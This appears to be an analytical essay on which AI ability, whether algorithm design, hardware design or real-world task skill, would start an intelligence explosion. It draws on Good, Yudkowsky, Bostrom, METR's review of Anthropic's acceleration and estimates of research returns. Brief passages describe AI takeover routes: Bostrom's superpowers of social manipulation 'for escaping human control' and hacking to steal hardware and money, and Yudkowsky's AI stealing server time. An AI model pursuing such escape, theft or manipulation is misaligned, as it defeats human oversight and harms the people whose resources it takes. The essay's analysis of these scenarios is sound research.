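# Which abilities an intelligence explosion would begin with: algorithm design, hardware design or real-world task skill

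## What an intelligence explosion is and three abilities it could start from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems themselves, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. It works through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which are then better at that same work. AI development depends on software, chips, the factories that make them and the money to pay for it all, so a capable AI system could speed up its own development at several points, though people usually picture a program that rewrites itself. Which point comes first affects when rapid growth could start, how fast it could go and how far.

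### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

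Economists have since challenged the word "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a machine could design its own successor without setting off an explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may stall because it needs something the machine cannot supply.

The phrase "the design of machines" is also imprecise, because it covers several kinds of work. A researcher who finds a better way to train an AI model and an engineer who lays out a faster chip both design intelligent machines, yet neither could do the other's job, and probably neither could run a chip factory. Good didn't need to distinguish these kinds of work because his machine beats people at all of them, but the distinction matters once an AI can be excellent at one and poor at another.

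There is a decent case that an explosion could start from such a lopsided AI. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Good's condition is sufficient but far more than necessary. At the lower end, natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or the ability to write a computer science paper, though it needed an enormous amount of trial and error. At the upper end, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working faster than any human and on many problems in parallel. He argues that if this AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. He guesses that the starting point lies between these two, and says that his guess rests mostly on ignorance. An AI in this range might be very good at computer science but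 have no talent for charming people.

### How later authors filled in the step

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion would begin with software. He used the name "seed AI" for a system designed to understand, modify and improve itself. He expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving while the system was weak, because the AI could then work only on small parts of itself where success was easy to measure. Human culture has also grown at an accelerating rate, but human brains hardly changed in the process, whereas a seed AI would improve its own equivalent of the brain.

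By 2013 Yudkowsky had a broader account, which he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and each of these lets it do more thinking. He counts it as self-improvement whether an AI rewrites its own code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money for more server time.

He uses an example from nuclear physics to show how much depends on the size of the returns, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads to an average of *k* further neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first artificial reactor, ran at a *k* of 1.0006 in December 1942, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released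 after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The speed of growth depends on the return from each cycle and on how long a cycle takes. For AI, the length of a cycle is the time lag between an improvement to AI and when the improved AI can work on the next one. Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. Returns that fall off quickly lead to an "intelligence fizzle". Returns just above the threshold lead to an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually adds to the ordinary growth of the world economy. High returns on short cycles lead to an intelligence explosion.

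Time lags are also why he expects an AI to improve its code before it builds factories. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in one year with one that returns 1.001-fold in one hour. An AI that could reinvest the hourly return every hour would multiply its investment more than six-thousandfold in a year. In his scenario, the AI therefore rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, and turns to building new processors only when those gains run out. This assumes that the software gains continue for long enough to make the AI far more capable than its makers, and nobody had measurements in 2013 that could settle whether they would.

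The philosopher Nick Bostrom approached the matter from the side of skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, gives them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for raising the AI's own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
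- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for making money.

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined at that kind of task. Bostrom also allows that AIs might have very different skill profiles, and that an AI strong in AI research could use that skill to build others it lacks, such as social skills. This makes intelligence amplification especially important among the superpowers. In a comment under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader in the group agreed that it mattered most but doubted that it was the only one an AI could start from. The reader argued that an AI with superhuman persuasion skills could get human AI researchers to help it, and that an AI good at business or hacking could raise the funds to do much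 the same.

That objection seems right, and it shows a limit of using Bostrom's list here. He chose the six abilities because they would help an AI take control of the world. The list does not name chip design, and it includes technology research for its use in weapons and surveillance. To study what would speed up AI itself, we need to divide abilities differently.

### The three abilities and their loops

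Better AI comes from several inputs. Researchers run experiments on chips and find better ways to train and use models. Engineers design better chips and better processes for making them. Factories make the chips, and money pays for the researchers, engineers, factories and electricity. A feedback loop exists wherever the resulting AI can increase one of these inputs.

**Algorithm design ability** is skill at improving AI software: training methods, data, architectures, code and ways of using a model. It drives the software loop, in which AI improves AI software and so gets better at improving it, with no new chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has as its central example an AI that does all the research and engineering at a leading AI company.

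**Hardware design ability** is skill at researching and designing better chips, chip-making processes and chip-making equipment. It drives the chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI, which designs better chips. Forethought's example is an AI that does all the thinking work in research and development at NVIDIA, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then makes better chips.

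**Real-world task skill** is competence at physical work and at open-ended paid work with unclear goals and slow feedback. It drives two loops. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining raw materials to building and operating the factories, and the extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. In the economic loop, AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more chips and research. Forethought does not count the economic loop among its three loops, but Cunningham and colleagues include it in their models, where higher output finances both computing power and data collection.

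| Ability | Loop | What the AI enlarges |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm design | Software | What each chip achieves, through better methods |
| Hardware design | Chip-technology | The quality of each new chip |
| Real-world task skill (physical work) | Chip-production | The number of chips and factories |
| Real-world task skill (paid work) | Economic | The money for chips and research |

Yudkowsky distinguishes an economic boom from an intelligence explosion. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computer owners run software copies of scanned human brains as skilled workers. The economy in this model doubles within months, but nothing in it is smarter than a person. Paid work by AI contributes to an intelligence explosion only to the extent that the proceeds go back into improving AI.

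Gains from such different sources are usually compared by their effect on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips buys 10,000 more of the same kind while its researchers make the training software three times as efficient. Its effective compute is now six times (2 × 3) what it was, so it can train a model that would have needed 60,000 chips with the old software. If each chip were also twice as fast, effective compute would be twelve times what it was.

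Researchers can measure software efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure is the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, better algorithms cut the compute requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

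Because the factors multiply, modest gains in several of them can produce a large overall gain. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes the same pattern across some thirty sublevels of improvement, where returns at each level shrink but the gains from different levels could multiply. The totals soon become unwieldy, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. In Forethought's figures, a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 corresponds to roughly three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase.

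Effective compute measures resources, though, and ability need not rise at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while capabilities did not, for example if models reached a ceiling. An AI might also get much better at the narrow task of optimizing AI research but improve little at the broader range of paid work.

### Three meanings of "begin with"

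Writers who say that an intelligence explosion would begin with software, or with robots, can mean at least three things.

They may mean *the work that AI automates first*, though being able to automate work is different from doing so. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements without help and at equal cost, but they add that companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

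They may mean *the loop that first speeds up measurably*, which depends on the pace of progress and not only on the order of automation. Forethought expects that software would pull ahead even if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, because a company can retrain a model sooner than a factory can adopt a new design and produce a stock of new chips.

Or they may mean *the loop that first sustains acceleration without growing human help*. This is the most demanding meaning, and it is easy to confuse with a measurable speed-up. Suppose AI takes over a line of research in which efficiency used to double once a year, and the next doubling takes only six months. If the doublings after that take eight months and then eleven, progress is slowing again, but if they take four and a half months and then three, it is still accelerating. The first six-month doubling is the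 same in both cases, so it can't show which one is under way. That depends on whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Forecasters call this relationship the returns to research effort, or *r*.

"Without growing human help" means that nothing from outside the loop has to increase. In the software loop, the number of researchers and the stock of chips both stay fixed. In the chip-production loop, the stock of chips grows, but AI and robots make it grow. Cunningham and colleagues call this condition self-sustaining acceleration, and they reserve "intelligence explosion" for a model in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Most other writers use the term more loosely, for any dramatic acceleration that AI drives.

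The three meanings can have different answers in the same future. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, and progress to speed up when that happens. But in one scenario it finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology are both too weak to keep progress accelerating. Growth becomes self-sustaining only after AI and robots also take over chip production, and that growth is slow at first but eventually extremely fast. In this scenario, software comes first in two of the meanings, but the third also requires automated chip production.

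Assessments of the present already depend on which meaning is used. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that signs of AI speeding up AI research had emerged over the previous year. But their rough calculation suggested that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

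## Algorithm design: how AI improves AI software, and how much of that work AI now does

Most of the signs that AI is speeding up AI research come from software work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish figures on how much of that work their models do. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. These figures measure different things.

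### One turn of the software loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that much of a language model's training is wasted on text it has already learned, and that a filter to skip such text would make training cheaper. The researcher, or an AI, writes the filter, trains a few small models with and without it, and compares the results. If the filter helps, someone decides whether to use it in the next large training run, which is too expensive to repeat casually. The company then trains the large model, which helps with the next idea.

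Much of this work now goes to coding agents, which are AI systems that work through a programming task by themselves, writing code, running it and responding to the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over. These figures are averages, and success rates differ widely between steps of research.

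People still come up with most of the main ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. Infobae (2026) reports the answers in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, credited people with every idea they named for either model. Researchers in pretraining, where a model first learns from huge amounts of text, did the same for GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra they described ideas they had worked out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

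At the next step, writing the code, the agents' success depends heavily on what the code is for. They completed only 25% of the tasks that involved code for inference, which means running finished models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. These rates are surprisingly low, since people often think of coding as the part of research that AI has already mastered. A likely reason is that changing a large system on which many other programs depend is much harder than writing an isolated script.

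Agents are uneven at running experiments too. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run, but at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring one. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 58% success rate for analyzing results, along with weak research judgment and experiment planning. OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop", poor output that needs close review before the company builds on it at a larger scale.

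Choosing what to scale up remains a human job. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that people still set the direction of its research, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Few mistakes in AI research waste as much computing power as scaling up the wrong system, because a large training run ties up chips that could have tested many other ideas.

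Once a company has trained a new model, it can use the model for research without waiting for a public release. METR learned of three recent Anthropic models that the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. If Anthropic put each one to work as soon as it was ready, the lag between an improvement and its use in further research was only a month or two. At OpenAI, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

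### Why AI may automate software research first

Software research happens entirely on computers, so an agent can read the code, run an experiment and look at the result without needing a robot or a laboratory. An improvement also spreads by copying. The filter in the example could go into every later training run from the day someone approved it.

A second reason is that much of the work has a result that a computer can check quickly. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 Astra are good examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes them from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The model must:

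- find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, given its code and logs;
- write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output;
- cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy;
- improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
- train a machine learning model on data from a competition, for comparison with reference solutions.

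A score for such a task can be used to train a model as well as to measure its ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring attempts. A company that can score a research task automatically can therefore train its models to do it better.

AI companies also have the right data for automating their own work, including years of code, records of successful and failed experiments, and now the corrections researchers make when an agent goes wrong. The first test on OpenAI's list uses this kind of material. An AI company that wanted to automate chip manufacturing would need comparable records from other firms, which have reasons to keep them private.

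The weak point in this case is the choice of what to research. In all of OpenAI's tests, a person has already chosen the problem, the measure of success and usually the budget. It's much harder to score the decision to work on a problem. The result may come only after a large training run, months later, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the company had backed a different idea. A model would have few such decisions to learn from, and luck would make it hard to tell which of them were good.

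Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and both companies have since produced stronger models. Still, the agents failed as one would expect if engineering is easier to automate than research judgment.

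Teams may be able to get around the lack of judgment by testing more ideas, though this takes extra compute. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who has seen promising directions emerge because people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each test takes little compute, a team can try all ten and needs less skill at picking a good one in advance. This works for ideas that show their value in small experiments. It doesn't help much with ideas that show their value only in a large training run, because no company can afford ten of those to find one success.

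It is also unclear how long people will keep their advantage. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers was sure they were better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last. The case that AI will automate software research before other kinds of research looks strong for the steps whose results can be scored quickly. Choosing a research direction has no quick score, so the case for that step rests on a guess that more training or more trial and error will make up for the lack of one.

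### How much of the research AI does

In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. This claim is compatible with a success rate of only 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition gives no success rate and allows for human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully at the time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more independent system, by March 2028.

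OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, also sets a formal threshold for AI self-improvement, one of its three risk categories. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI judged that none of its three new models reached that level. Four months later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, its first such rating for a model released outside the company. Its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol fell short, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

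OpenAI's researchers seem to agree with the rating. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The comparison is with an engineer, though, and a good engineer can be extremely useful without ever deciding what a team should study. Mowshowitz thinks the formal tests alone give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

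Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining three-quarters is no harder to automate than the first quarter, which seems doubtful if companies hand over the easiest work first.

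Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working entirely alone. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute little of what matters most, because that share doesn't measure how much each piece of work improved the next model.

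### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR tried to measure the improvement itself. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its researchers examined data that Anthropic normally keeps secret, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR published the report, which is about 100 pages long, on November 5, and Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

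The researchers asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. To answer the first question, they used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research institute Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many tests into a single number for each model. When those numbers are plotted against time, steady progress gives a straight line and faster progress gives a steeper one. Anthropic's version may weight abilities differently from Epoch's. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it includes more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps.

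Since October 2025, the line for Anthropic's models has been 1.9 times as steep as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means the company made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Anthropic's estimate, in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Based on everything it had seen, including the evidence that Anthropic later removed, METR puts the current rate at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

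It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. Companies usually get better models by using more computing power to train them, but METR is confident that a faster increase in Anthropic's training compute does not explain the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have played a large part in late 2025, but METR doubts that they can account for an acceleration that has lasted a year. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which suggests that AI contributed. METR's best guess is that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, that would be 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

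The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the 1.9 figure. As 80,000 Hours reports, he points out that Claude Mythos, one of the models in the data, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Large runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability, and fitting a straight line to the scores can make that jump look like a lasting increase in speed. After allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. His figure lies outside METR's confidence interval but doesn't contradict it, because the interval only covers uncertainty about the slope on the assumption that a change of slope is the right description, which Ord disputes. However, METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a result of about two.

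Comparison with other companies also makes the acceleration look smaller. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's public index, but by November the two companies' best models were almost level. A company that is catching up can improve unusually fast for a while without the whole field speeding up. METR acknowledges this possibility, and also that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored low because the company tuned them less closely to the tests than its rivals tuned theirs. iXBT reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, which is only about 1.2 times Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two periods overlap, however, and the two versions of the index may differ. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, by contrast, checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was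 convinced.

According to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the published scores were the main part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80%. McCandlish defended the removals, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR agrees that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. It adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several possible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

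There is some reason to trust METR. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also concluded that there had been a substantial acceleration, which its team had not expected. The claim that Anthropic has sped up is fairly secure, since even Ord's reading supports it. The factor of two is plausible but depends partly on METR's word, and the 80% depends on it almost entirely.

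These estimates apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how much progress has also sped up on messy tasks whose goals are hard to define. This limit matters especially for the software loop. Training works best on tasks with a clear score, and the index contains only such tasks, so it may measure gains where they are largest. METR also lists reasons why the estimates could be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, AI may soon take over more research tasks, and the index has at times understated the practical effect of new models. In mathematics, for example, test scores have not risen much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

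Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company put the acceleration below that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly based on what it expects from its next models.

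METR looked for obstacles that might stop further progress within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas, and found no significant ones. It is not confident in this, because its view changed several times as it learned more.

### Code, productivity and the speed of progress

A twofold acceleration seems modest next to two of Anthropic's other figures, but all three could be accurate because they measure different things. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

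AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much sooner a project finishes. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four for writing code, three for waiting while experiments run, and three for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does all the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take six weeks. AI's share of the code can also rise because code has become easier to produce. Researchers may then ask for extra charts and tools that nobody would have written before, and these count toward the share whether or not they lead to a better model.

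Self-reports of productivity are also unreliable because people judge it badly. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomized trial that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The tools made them 19% less productive, but they believed they had become 20% more productive. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the result may not hold for today's agents, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping or hurting.

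METR has been skeptical of such surveys ever since. Months before its work on Anthropic's internal data, METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into answering them. Even if an employee is right about a twelvefold gain on some task, the company will not become twelve times as fast if other tasks still hold up the work.

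In a more careful survey, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive, because 60% of the team with agents would match the full team without them. This is a rough calculation from answers to a hypothetical question, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the twelvefold gain in the polls.

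The speed of capability gains is the closest measure of what matters for an intelligence explosion, because it tracks how soon better models arrive. It also includes the effects of other causes, such as new staff and larger training runs, so someone has to work out AI's contribution separately. It also may not rise in step with research productivity, because improvements may get harder to find. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely for this reason, and because progress has depended so much on computing power. In the ten-week project, six weeks remain once coding takes almost no time. Half of that time goes to waiting for experiments, and extra researchers, human or AI, can't make the chips run faster.

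## Whether better algorithms can sustain growth on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI does all the software research at a company that gets no more chips. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then look for the next one. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Which of these happens depends on whether one number, *r*, is above or below a threshold, and published estimates of *r* fall on both sides.

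### The test

Cunningham and colleagues build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a chip does when running it, and let *L* be the amount of research labor. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = c × S^(1−β) × L^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the gain from parallel work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number raises the pace by only about 40%. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, c × L^λ / S^β. If β is 1 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles.

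A human team can keep growth steady only by hiring. Cunningham and colleagues note that stable growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-increasing research effort. Full automation changes this, because the workforce then grows with the software. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *S*. Substituting *S* for *L* makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

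Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of the software takes six months. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. Ten doublings, which make the software a thousand times as good, take 26 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 8, 11 and 15 months, and ten take almost 27 years.

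With *r* at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 29 months. Nothing real can grow like that, but the equation allows it because it assumes that each improvement raises research output immediately, whereas a company has to build and train a new system first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if that time doesn't shrink this way.

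Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay to the model. His ratio of feedback strength to the rate at which research gets harder equals *r* in the simple model above. If the ratio is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold per year. More computing power can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise the limit. Burtsev also finds that fast progress doesn't show that a company has crossed the threshold, since a large budget can produce it too. A company can also be above the threshold for some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

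The value of *r* can also fall as research goes on. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI is good at improving only the first. Even if AI cuts the first process's compute to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before, so its efficiency only doubles. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that does calculations on a chip, which runs at 50% efficiency and so can't improve by more than a factor of two. They expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can work on whatever is holding it back.

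### Estimates of *r* and the data behind them

Researchers can estimate *r* without measuring λ and β separately. If software has improved at a steady rate for some years, the growth of the research workforce must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research workforce grows about 2.4-fold. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

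Earlier researchers used the same kind of ratio for other kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess, among other fields, in 2024. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for subfields of AI. That year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought started with a figure for computer vision, raised it because software also gives AI new abilities, and lowered it because experiments need compute.

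| Estimate | Basis | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

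Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range has no values below 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) cites estimates of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving programs, so the result depends heavily on the field chosen. It gives about a 50% chance that software alone could keep progress accelerating, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

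These estimates depend heavily on the assumed rate of past improvement in AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects measurements of how long efficiency takes to double, so that AI reaches the same performance with half the compute. The doubling time was 16 months for training image recognition systems, four to six months for translation, four months for the board game Go, and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, it was about eight months for training and 3.6 months for the cost of running them. Forethought settles on six months for language models. If the research workforce doubles about every ten months, as in Tadepalli's figures, an efficiency doubling time of 16 months would imply an *r* of 0.6, and one of four months would imply an *r* of 2.4.

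Measures of efficiency also leave out part of the progress. OpenAI made its GPT-3.5 model much more useful by turning it into ChatGPT, but a measure of the compute needed for a fixed task would hardly reflect the change. Forethought thinks new abilities may have contributed even more than efficiency, so the ratios may be too low.

The figures for research labor mostly count all of a company's employees, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that total headcount may not track the number of researchers. Tadepalli's two growth rates also come from different periods. His staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while his main measure of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. The ratio of the two rates is only meaningful if both were steady throughout.

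A more serious doubt is whether past gains would have been possible without more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. According to Tadepalli, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The improvement that didn't depend on size was only about 2.6-fold over those eleven years. If the numerator included only that improvement, *r* would be about 0.1.

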